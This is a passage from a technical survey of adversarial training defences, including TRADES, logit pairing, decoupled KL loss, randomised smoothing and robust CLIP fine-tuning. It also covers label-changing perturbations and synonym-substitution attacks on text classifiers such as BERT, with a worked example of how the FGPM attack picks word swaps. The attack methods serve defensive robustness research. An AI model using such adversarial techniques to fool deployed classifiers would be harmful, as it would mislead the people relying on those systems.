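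The two attacks can select different perturbations, most obviously when the model is already wrong. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat has logits (1, 3, 0) for cat, dog and a third class, so the model predicts a dog. One allowed perturbation changes the logits to (0, 5, 0) and another to (4, 1, 0). ALP's attack selects the first, because its cross-entropy for the correct class is 5.01, compared with 0.07 for the second. The TRADES attack selects the second, because its KL divergence from the clean prediction is 2.24, compared with 0.27 for the first, even though the second perturbation corrects the mistake. The TRADES penalty then trains the model to predict a dog on that perturbed image too, and only the cross-entropy on the clean image trains it to predict a cat.

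Because the penalty needs no labels, Zhang and colleagues note that unlabelled images can help to estimate it, as in VAT.

### Whether the matched attack explains why TRADES lasted

Running PGD for longer barely affected TRADES. With 1/λ = 6, the CIFAR10 model's accuracy was 56.61% against 20 steps and 56.43% against 1,000. With 1/λ = 1, its accuracy against 1,000 steps was lower, at 48.90%, but its accuracy on clean inputs was higher, at 88.64% compared with 84.92%.

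The stronger model led the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues by 9.6 points under 20-step PGD and still led by 9.0 under AutoAttack. ALP's lead on the same dataset was much smaller, and it nearly disappeared when Summers and Dinneen switched from PGD to SPSA.

TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where outsiders chose the attacks. The challenge used Tiny ImageNet and drew about 2,000 submissions. Defences were scored by the average size of the smallest perturbation that caused a mistake, and TRADES scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up. The attackers saw only predicted labels, not gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the result.

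This durability may come from using an attack that maximises the same gap that training minimises. The model then has less opportunity to keep the gap small at the perturbations it trains on and large elsewhere. ALP gives it more opportunity to do so, because it measures the gap at perturbations chosen to raise the cross-entropy rather than the gap itself.

But no experiment here isolates the effect of the matched attack. Zhang and colleagues did not include ALP in their comparison, and TRADES also differs from ALP in comparing probabilities and having no cross-entropy term for the perturbed image. They trained a CIFAR10 model with the penalty from stability training, which pairs each image with a randomly noisy copy, and it scored 94.64% on clean images and 0.15% under 20-step PGD. Pairing without an attack evidently gives almost no protection against PGD, but ALP does run an attack during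 training.

The comparison also mixes two tasks. ALP failed on ImageNet against changes of up to 16 levels per pixel. On CIFAR10, with half that limit, it lost only 0.2 points when Summers and Dinneen increased PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps, about as little as TRADES did. Part of the apparent difference between ALP and TRADES therefore comes from ImageNet being a harder benchmark than CIFAR10. VAT also counts slightly against the matched-attack explanation, since it has a matched attack but did worse than ALP on MNIST, though only in a test without published figures. The matched attack probably helps, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

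Tests can also make TRADES look more robust than it is, as *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) discusses.

### A squared logit distance inside KL divergence

The choice between logits and probabilities turns out to be less stark than it looks. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that training with KL divergence has the same gradients as training with a sum of two simpler losses. Write *z* and *p* for the clean logits and probabilities, and *z̃* and *q* for the perturbed ones:

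$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}p_j p_k\Big[(z_j-z_k)-(\tilde z_j-\tilde z_k)\Big]^2\;-\;\sum_j p_j\ln q_j$$

The first part is a weighted squared difference of logits. Its gradient is computed with the weights *p<sub>j</sub>p<sub>k</sub>* and the perturbed logits held constant, so this part changes only the clean logits. The second part is a cross-entropy with the clean prediction as its target, and it changes only the perturbed logits. The sum of the two parts has the same gradients as the KL divergence but a different value. For the cat, the sum is 0.62 + 2.09 = 2.71, while the KL divergence is 1.82.

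The first part depends on how much the logit gap between each pair of classes changes. Cat leads dog by 3 on the clean image and trails it by 2 on the perturbed one, a change of 5. The changes for cat and horse and for dog and horse are 3 and −2. The squares add up to 25 + 9 + 4 = 38, which is three times 12.67, the squared distance between the logits after removing the shift in their means. If all pairs had equal weight, this part would therefore be ALP's penalty without the shift, up to a constant factor. KL divergence instead gives most of the weight to pairs of classes that are likely under the model. The weight is 0.044 for cat and dog and 0.0008 for dog and horse.

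The two penalties also treat the clean image differently. In the worked pair, ALP with λ = 0.5 pushed the clean cat logit down by 3 and the perturbed one up by 3. KL divergence with the clean distribution as its first argument pushes the clean one down by 0.27 and the perturbed one up by 0.82. As the model becomes more certain about the clean image, the weights approach zero, and so does the pull on that image's logits. A loss of this form therefore causes less of what Waseda and colleagues call corruption, where a good prediction is pulled towards a bad one. The shrinking weights are also one form of the fading gradients that Kannan and colleagues suspected in VAT.

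Cui and colleagues regard the asymmetry as a flaw, so they let the squared term act on the perturbed logits as well. They also compute its weights from the average prediction for each class, because a misclassified image would otherwise put the most weight on the wrong class. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a version that keeps the weights of the individual image but flattens them by raising them to the power 0.4. The table gives their results on CIFAR100 with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. The baseline is TRADES with two later refinements to its training.

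| Loss | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, unchanged | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared term acts on both sets of logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| The same, with flatter weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| The same, with flatter weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows should agree, since the losses have the same gradients, so the 0.09 points between them give some idea of the noise. The change to both sets of logits adds 0.2 points, which is not much more than that. Flatter weights add 1.3 points. The 2023 paper credited the improvement mainly to the class averages, but it computed them by dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 before the softmax, which also flattens the weights. Without the temperature, accuracy was 31.35% under AutoAttack and only 59.99% on clean images.

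So the most useful change moves the loss closer to ALP's unweighted squared distance. In the cat example, the power of 0.4 reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest weights from about 55 to 5. There is a similar result in distillation, where a small model learns to copy a larger one. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) shows that KL divergence approaches logit matching as the temperature rises, and finds that squared error on the logits outperforms KL divergence. This supports using squared distance to copy outputs, but not as a defence, because distillation involves no attacker.

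The gain over TRADES also appears to hold under stronger attack. The new loss led by 0.7 points under 20-step PGD and by 1.6 under AutoAttack, the stronger of the two. If the gain came from gradient masking, the lead would normally shrink under the stronger attack. The gain is small, though, and extra data makes it smaller. When Cui and colleagues replaced only the KL term in an existing method that trains on millions of generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.83% to 39.18% on CIFAR100 and from 67.31% to 67.75% on CIFAR10.

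### Consistency under random noise, with a certificate

All these accuracies are only upper bounds. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input can shift the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a large enough majority can't change. If the winning class has a share *p* of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, the prediction is constant for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

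$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and 99% certifies 1.16.

The radius thus depends directly on how consistently the underlying classifier labels noisy copies of the same image. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) add a simple penalty on inconsistent predictions under noise to ordinary training, and report that it improves certified robustness surprisingly well. They also found training stable over a wide range of penalty strengths. The same kind of pairing failed completely against PGD in stability training, which leaves a single classifier that an attacker can search for weak points. Smoothing differs in that it also averages predictions over the noise at test time.

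Gradient masking can't produce this improvement, because the certificate is calculated by counting votes, without using gradients or assuming anything about the attacker's method. The vote share is estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

However, the guarantee covers smaller changes than the attacks in the earlier tests made. Changing every value of a CIFAR10 image by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 1.74 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.74 requires a vote share above 99.9%.

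### Pairing features in image encoders

Kannan and colleagues suggested that matching the intermediate features of clean and adversarial images might also help. Features are the natural choice for an image encoder such as CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes and therefore no class logits to pair. CLIP represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers, and the list for a picture is close to the list for its caption. Many multimodal models pass the features from such an encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture.

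In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder using the squared distance between features as the gap. For each training image, an attack looks for the perturbation that moves the fine-tuned encoder's features furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image. Training then reduces that distance. As in TRADES, the attack and the penalty use the same measure, and neither needs a label.

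Here the target comes from a frozen copy of the original encoder, which avoids two problems of ALP. Training can't move the target towards the perturbed image's features, and the encoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking all its features, because that would move them away from a target of fixed size. The new features also stay close to those the language model was trained on, so the language model can use the new encoder without retraining.

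A frozen target also preserves the original encoder's errors. Squared distance weights every direction in feature space equally, but the language model may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. An attacker who directly targets the language model's answers may therefore still find a small change in the features that alters them.

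## The assumption that a perturbation leaves the label unchanged

The penalties described so far treat any difference between the outputs for two related inputs as an error. This is right only if the two inputs have the same correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the assumption in terms of a labelling oracle *O*, an idealised judge that gives the true label of any input. For an input *x* and every allowed perturbation δ,

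$$O(x+\delta)=O(x)$$

In experiments, a panel of people stands in for the oracle.

### Matching labels and matching scores

Adversarial training assumes only that the label stays the same, but logit pairing also requires every logit to stay the same. Suppose a clear photograph of a cat has logits (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and horse. A perturbation makes the animal harder to recognise, although people would still call it a cat, and the model outputs (2, 1, 0). Its probability for cat falls from 0.94 to 0.67, which may be reasonable for a less clear picture. The label is unchanged, but the squared distance between the logits is 4, so the penalty pushes the model to be as confident about the unclear picture as about the clear one.

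Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that such shifts are a general problem. They give each image a true label distribution, which we can think of as the share of people who would choose each label. If perturbing images lowers the share for "cat" from 100% to 90% but training still labels them all "cat", then in effect 10% of the labels are wrong. They prove a lower bound on this noise that grows with the size of the perturbation and the ambiguity of the original images. The proof assumes smoothness conditions and an attack on a classifier that already predicts the true distribution, so it doesn't establish how large the noise is in practice.

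Dong and colleagues' experimental evidence is indirect. They perturbed a set of CIFAR10 images once, kept the original labels, and trained a network on them with standard training. With perturbations of up to 16 levels per pixel, the test error fell and then rose again, as it often does when labels are noisy. With random Gaussian noise, the error did not rise, even at 80 levels. As a remedy, they label each perturbed image with an adversarially trained model's rescaled prediction for that image. ALP instead uses the clean image's scores as the target, so any mismatch between the two images' true label distributions remains.

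The penalty does not use the labels, so it does not distinguish pairs whose labels differ from pairs whose labels match. In the earlier example, the squared distance is 13 whether the second picture shows a disguised cat or a real dog.

### Cancelling and pausing an alarm

"Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm", whose intents differ in the data of Einolghozati and colleagues, could pass for paraphrases. To see what the penalty does to such a pair, take a model that computes one logit *z* per sentence and gives "cancel" the probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) and "pause" the rest. Let *a* be the logit of "Cancel the alarm" and *b* that of "Pause the alarm". If both sentences have their correct labels, the loss is

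$$\ln(1+e^{-a})+\ln(1+e^{b})+\lambda(a-b)^2$$

Without the penalty, training would raise *a* and lower *b* indefinitely. With it, there is a single best pair of values, because the loss is strictly convex. Replacing (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, −*a*) leaves the loss unchanged, so at the minimum *b* = −*a*. Writing *u* for *a* gives

$$2\ln(1+e^{-u})+4\lambda u^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

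$$\frac{1}{1+e^{u}}=4\lambda u$$

The left side is the probability of the wrong intent. With λ = 1, the solution is *u* ≈ 0.118, so the wrong intent has a probability of 0.47 and the right one 0.53.

| λ | Logit *u* | Probability of the right intent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 2.29 | 0.91 |

The model still classifies both sentences correctly in every row, but at λ = 1 its probabilities are close to chance. With a separate logit for each intent, the squared distance for the same probabilities is half as large, and the probability at λ = 1 is 0.56. A real model shares its parameters among thousands of sentences, so these figures describe only the effect of one bad pair.

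The result is worse if only the original sentence has a label. The loss is then

$$\ln(1+e^{-a})+\lambda(a-b)^2$$

Setting *b* equal to *a* removes the penalty, and raising both removes the rest of the loss. For any λ above zero, training therefore moves the predicted probability that "Pause the alarm" means cancel towards 1. A smaller λ only slows this down. With *a* = 4 and *b* = −2, the penalty pushes *b* upwards by 12 at λ = 1 and by 0.12 at λ = 0.01.

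This case is realistic because the penalty that Einolghozati and colleagues apply to intents doesn't need a label for the paraphrase. They set λ to 0.01, but the 0.91 in the table doesn't apply to a paraphrase without a label. Only other training sentences labelled "pause" can protect the model from learning the mistake. Copying the original label onto the paraphrase, as data augmentation does, would teach the model the same mistake more directly.

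### Images that change class within the limit

For images, limiting the size of the perturbation is supposed to guarantee that the label stays correct. On MNIST, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture grey, but perturbations much smaller than that can also change the correct label.

For each of 100 test digits, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then altered the digit to resemble that image as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and the researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

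| Limit per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Label changed, automatic method | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A limit of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, and Mosbach and colleagues used the same limit in their MNIST tests of ALP. PGD may not find these particular perturbations during training. But a model that gave the original label everywhere within the limit, which is the aim of adversarial training, would misclassify about a quarter of the digits altered by hand.

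Tramèr and colleagues call this failure, in which the true label changes but the prediction does not, excessive invariance. They found it in a model proven to be at least 87% accurate at a perturbation limit of 0.4. The proof is valid, but it counts the original label as correct even when the perturbation has changed the true label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

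Robust models did worse than ordinary ones in this test. On images that people labeled differently after a perturbation with a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and a network trained against PGD never did. There were few such images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found this pattern when they trained a series of models with increasing limits. Even models trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one.

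Such a model can still do well on the ordinary test set, because MNIST contains features that predict the label without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset, and remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

MNIST allows unusually large perturbations, so its figures don't apply directly to photographs. But Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16 levels, the limit in the ImageNet tests of ALP, made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and both are ImageNet classes. A random change of the same size has no such effect.

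*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 10% of attacked CIFAR10 images no longer fit their original labels under the usual limit of 8 levels. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best model, which was 74% accurate, and showed people images that had fooled it. The study was small, so the figure is rough, but nobody designed these images to fool people. They also cite evidence that attacks on robust networks mislead people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. If so, the assumption becomes less accurate as adversarial training makes networks more robust.

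### Synonyms with the wrong meaning

An attack on text can replace words with synonyms, which are meant to preserve the sentence's meaning. In the film review "I highly recommend it", "commend" is an acceptable substitute for "recommend". "Urge" is not, because it is a synonym only for the sense in "the travel agent recommends not to travel". One attack, PWWS, can make this mistake because it ignores which sense the sentence uses when it takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that lists a word's senses separately. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked how often this happens.

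They examined 4,140 adversarial examples against a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words. Only about 20% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75% were synonyms for another of its senses. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, and usually made the sentence ungrammatical.

Attacks that use language models or word embeddings to suggest substitutes did no better. Of the 30 candidates Chiang and Lee collected for each word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense when the candidates came from an embedding, and 0.08 when the language model BERT filled in a blank. BERT's candidates sometimes included antonyms.

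A word with the wrong sense doesn't always change the label, though. An article about football is still about sport if "urge" replaces "recommend". The 75% measures damage to the meaning, and the share of changed topics is probably much lower. Earlier studies with human judges, which Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) cite in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found that synonym attacks mostly preserve the label. For ALP, changes to the meaning matter as well as changes to the label, because a garbled sentence may justify lower confidence even when its label stays the same.

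### Tests in which the answer should change

A model that always gave the same answer would pass every test of whether harmless changes alter its output, and would reduce the pairing penalty to zero. Detecting this kind of failure requires changing the input's meaning and checking that the output changes too.

*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) applies both kinds of test to systems that generate replies. Its should-not-change tests swap neighbouring words, drop common words, add grammatical errors or paraphrase the input. Its should-change tests add a negation ("I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee") or substitute an antonym ("install" becomes "uninstall").

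They tested two models on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The score measures how well the technical verbs and nouns in a model's reply match those in the real reply. A high score is good in a should-not-change test but bad in a should-change test, because there it means the model is still replying to the original request.

One of the models scored 5.94 for verbs on the original inputs and 4.25 after automatic paraphrasing. Its scores after negation (6.06) and antonym substitution (5.85) did not differ significantly from the original score. The model was therefore sensitive to wording but apparently not to whether the user wanted something.

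These scores are very low, but the replies did change. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, the replies before and after negation scored 0.69, and those before and after swapping neighbouring words scored 0.71. Negation therefore changed the replies about as much as a harmless scrambling of the word order did, which still suggests that the model made little use of the negation.

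A clearer result came from a task in which two bots compare private databases to find the one entry they share. They succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% of the time when Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of database items with a random one, so the bots were ignoring the other words.

### When robustness to synonyms costs sensitivity to antonyms

Chen and colleagues used the antonym test to check whether training against synonym attacks makes models excessively invariant. In one of their tasks, a model classifies a sentence as following from a premise, contradicting it, or neither. One model correctly classified "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" as following from a premise about employers still driving. After an antonym swap changed "Employers" to "employee", the model gave the same answer with 99.5% confidence.

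They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training and keeps the original label. They also tried A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training for text. The table gives the success rates of the attacks, so lower is better. A synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes, and an antonym attack succeeds if it stays the same.

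| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER cut the success of synonym attacks by more than two thirds but made antonym attacks more successful, by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in recognising duplicate questions. The models' accuracy on ordinary sentences changed by less than two points, so testing only on those sentences would not have revealed the problem.

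The trade-off does not always appear. A2T reduced the success of synonym attacks by 11 to 15 points on the first task and barely affected antonym attacks. On duplicate questions, it reduced BERT's vulnerability to antonyms from 44.9% to 36.3%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, SAFER made the models more vulnerable on duplicate questions but not significantly more vulnerable on the first task. Excessive invariance seems to depend on how strongly the training enforces invariance and on the type of change tested.

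None of these models used logit pairing. A strong pairing penalty on synonym swaps might well have a similar effect, because it enforces the same invariance, but these results don't test that.

### Counterfactual logit pairing

Sometimes the aim is to make a model ignore a word that does change the meaning. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a classifier that detects toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. To correct this, they paired each comment with a counterfactual, a copy in which another identity term replaces the original one. In counterfactual logit pairing, the loss is

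$$\sum_{x} J(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lvert g(x)-g(x')\rvert$$

where *J* is the ordinary loss, *g* is the logit, *f*(*x*) is the resulting probability and *x*′ is a random counterfactual of *x*. The penalty uses the absolute difference instead of its square, and the counterfactual needs no label.

Garg and colleagues trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments with 35 identity terms. Without pairing, changing the identity term in short non-toxic comments from another forum moved the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.140 on average. Pairing with λ = 1 reduced this gap to 0.007. Overall performance hardly changed. At λ = 5, the model gave both example sentences a 14% probability of being toxic. Adding counterfactuals with copied labels to the training set reduced the gap only to 0.127. For 12 identity terms left out of training, pairing reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076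 at best.

Some pairs should get different predictions. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and say the penalty should exclude them, since equal predictions could harm the more vulnerable group.

The calculation for the alarm requests also shows what happens when the two comments have their own, opposite labels. If the penalty counts the pair once, the loss at *b* = −*a* is 2 ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>) + 2λ*u* for *u* ≥ 0. At the minimum, the right label has a probability of 1 − λ when λ is below 0.5, and exactly 0.5 when λ is larger. The probability is therefore 0.95 with λ = 0.05, but with λ = 1 the model gives both comments the same output. With the squared penalty at λ = 1, the probability would be 0.53.

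Garg and colleagues had no list of asymmetric pairs, so they tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected few such pairs. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, nearly as far as the 0.010 it reached with the penalty on all comments. The model had learned almost the same embedding for every identity term, and it used these embeddings in toxic comments too. Leaving a pair out of the penalty therefore doesn't preserve the difference between its outputs if the model applies what it learned from other pairs.

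This made the classifier miss some toxic comments. Among test comments with identity terms, the model with λ = 5 got 83 wrong that the original model had got right. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, so bad pairs explain only about a third of the new errors. The new model also corrected 20 of the original model's errors, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

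### Keeping bad pairs out

People are the best judges of whether a perturbation preserves the label, because the labels come from people. Einolghozati and colleagues relied on them for their test set, but checking training data takes far more work. With 25,000 training sentences and up to five paraphrases of each, people might have to check 125,000 paraphrases. They couldn't check every PGD image, since the attack makes new ones at every update. They could still check a random sample to estimate how common bad pairs are.

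Automatic filters avoid this work but are unreliable. A common one measures the similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words. Chiang and Lee tested how well it separates synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense. It scored 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did much better at rejecting antonyms, scoring 0.98, because the embedding's designers had pushed antonyms apart.

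Filters that compare whole sentences rated sentences with antonyms about as similar to the original as sentences with proper synonyms. A grammar checker also missed most errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, it reported about one error per sentence.

Better filters are possible, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance measure always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, one could classify any new input correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest. The proof doesn't rule out a filter that removes only the worst pairs, which is enough in practice.

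Reducing λ limits the damage when both inputs have correct labels, as the alarm example shows. But the penalty applies to every pair, so a smaller λ also weakens it for pairs that do share a label. If both labels are available, dropping the pairs whose labels differ makes more sense. If the second input has no label, reducing λ only makes it easier for the rest of the training data to counteract the error.

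Another approach adds pairs that should differ. For should-change inputs, Niu and Bansal used a max-margin loss:

$$\max\left(0,\; M+\log P(t\mid a)-\log P(t\mid s)\right)$$

Here *t* is the correct reply to the original input *s*, *a* is the input with the changed meaning, and *M* is a margin of 0.1. If log *P* is −20 for the original request and −20.05 for the negated one, the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero once negation lowers the reply's log probability by at least 0.1. With this training, the score on negated requests fell from 6.06 to 5.01, as it should, and the score on normal requests stayed about the same. But human judges preferred the new model's replies to normal requests in only 34% of comparisons, and the old model's in 41%. With antonym training, they preferred the new model's replies by 40% to 31%.

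Balanced adversarial training, the method in the last row of the table above, combines both kinds of pair. Chen and colleagues give each sentence a synonym version and an antonym version and add the loss

$$\max\left(0,\; d(x,x_{\text{syn}})+m-d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences. With a margin *m* of 1 and distances of 0.1 for the synonym version and 0.2 for the antonym version, the loss is 0.9. The model can lower it by moving the synonym version closer or the antonym version further away. Shrinking all the distances together is no longer a way to remove the penalty, because the loss would then approach 1.

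Both attacks succeeded less often after balanced adversarial training than after ordinary training, and accuracy on normal sentences hardly changed. But the method protected against synonym attacks much less well than SAFER. On BERT, these attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for SAFER. In 2023, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* reported that no existing approach improved resistance to label-changing perturbations while preserving resistance to ordinary ones. For text, balanced adversarial training comes close to doing both when compared with ordinary training, but not when compared with the strongest defence against synonyms.

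Using pairs that should have different labels also requires assuming that the change alters the label. If "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" becomes "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun", it still follows that we should do something outdoors. Chen and colleagues left out examples whose labels an antonym was unlikely to change, and chose tasks in which a single antonym usually breaks the relation between two sentences. For tasks without this property, someone would again have to check the pairs.

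## Logit pairing against synonym substitution in text classifiers

Logit pairing needs an attack that can perturb every training example at every update. PGD does this for images but not for words, because a small step from a word's embedding does not land on another word's embedding. Rounding to the nearest word usually restores the original, and a step long enough to reach another word may reach one with an unrelated meaning.

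### Perturbing word vectors or swapping words

One solution is to skip the rounding and feed the perturbed word vectors directly to the rest of the network. PGD then works much as it does for images. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this requires no list of synonyms, so the defender does not have to guess which words an attacker will use. But an attacker can only enter real words, not points between them, so training on such points protects against real swaps only if the swaps affect the model in a similar way.

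The alternative is to search among real words. Every candidate is a text that an attacker could send, but there are far too many to test. If each word of a 40-word news item has eight permitted substitutes, the item has 9<sup>40</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>38</sup>. Earlier attacks narrowed the search by running the model on altered texts and measuring its confidence in the correct class. The greedy search attack (GSA) tries every permitted swap and keeps the one that lowers confidence the most. PWWS also considers how much confidence falls when a word is deleted. Genetic attacks keep a population of altered texts and recombine them. All of these attacks must run the model many times for each text.

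### The Fast Gradient Projection Method

In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) present FGPM, an attack that uses the gradient to choose among real words. It first builds a synonym set for each word in the text, made up of every word whose vector lies within 0.5 of that word's vector. The vectors come from GloVe, a published collection, and are adjusted by counter-fitting so that antonyms don't count as similar words.

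FGPM then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector and scores every permitted swap from word *w* to synonym *ŵ*:

$$\text{score} = (\hat{w}-w)\cdot\nabla_{w}J$$

This is the length of the gradient times the distance the swap moves the vector in the gradient's direction. It estimates how much the swap would raise the loss *J*, assuming the loss is roughly linear nearby.

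Suppose a review contains the words "good film", word vectors have two dimensions, and the gradient is (2, −1) for "good" and (0.5, 1) for "film".

| Swap | Change in the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good → fine | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| good → decent | (0.1, −0.4) | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| film → movie | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| film → picture | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.0 |

FGPM keeps the best synonym for each word, "decent" for "good" and "movie" for "film", and makes the swap with the higher score, which changes the review to "decent film". "Fine" is closer to "good", but moving to it would raise the loss less. An attack on the word vector could move it 0.5 along the gradient for an estimated rise of 1.12, almost twice as much as the swap to "decent", but the resulting point would not correspond to a word.

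If the model still classifies the text correctly, FGPM computes new gradients and makes another swap. It always chooses from the synonym sets of the original words, because a chain of synonyms could drift away from the original meaning. The attack succeeds if the model makes a mistake with fewer than 25% of the words changed. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, replacing "student" with "schoolchildren" and "studying" with "explore" changed the model's classification of a question about time management from education to business.

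Each FGPM swap takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of candidates. For the 40-word text with eight substitutes per word, GSA would need 320 forward passes to choose its first swap. On average, FGPM was about 20 times faster than GSA, the next fastest attack overall, and 970 times faster than IGA, an improved genetic attack.

This speed matters because adversarial training needs new examples as the model changes. For a convolutional network (CNN) on AG's News, a set of news items in four topics, FGPM took 8 seconds to attack 200 texts and GSA took 276. At those rates, one pass over the 120,000 training texts would take about 80 minutes with FGPM and 46 hours with GSA. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) built their adversarial training baseline by using PWWS to generate examples equal to only 10% of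 the training set and then retraining the model.

FGPM's linear estimate sometimes misses good swaps. FGPM reduced that CNN's accuracy to 37.5%, the same as PWWS, while IGA reduced it to 30.0%. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, FGPM reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, to 17.0%, while IGA reduced it to 5.5%.

Training with FGPM is still slow. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) measured 15 minutes per pass over a set of film reviews, compared with one minute for ordinary training. For an LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, the times were 573 minutes with FGPM and 13 minutes with ordinary training.

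### Adding the pairing penalty

Wang and colleagues combine FGPM with logit pairing in a defence called ATFL. Its loss is

$$\alpha J(x,y)+(1-\alpha)J(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda\,\lVert F(x)-F(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert$$

where *F* gives the logits, *x*<sub>adv</sub> is the text that FGPM produces against the current model, and α and λ are both 0.5. The formula does not square the distance, unlike that of Kannan and colleagues. For the cat and its perturbed version in the earlier example, it would be √13, or 3.6, instead of 13. If the norm is L2, its gradient has the same size whether the logits are far apart or almost equal, so the pull doesn't fade as they approach each other.

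Wang and colleagues compared ATFL with two other defences, SEM and interval bound propagation (IBP). SEM, from the 2019 paper, replaces every word in a cluster of synonyms with a single code before the model reads the text. IBP computes limits on the model's output over all permitted swaps and trains the model to classify correctly even in the worst case. They ran five attacks on 200 texts per dataset: FGPM, GSA, PWWS, IGA and an older gradient attack restricted to synonyms. The table gives accuracy on the full clean test set, then the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. DBPedia is a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, and a Bi-LSTM is a network that reads text in both directions.

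| Dataset and model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, ATFL | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, SEM | Attacked, IBP | Attacked, ATFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, CNN | 92.3% | 91.8% | 30.0% | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
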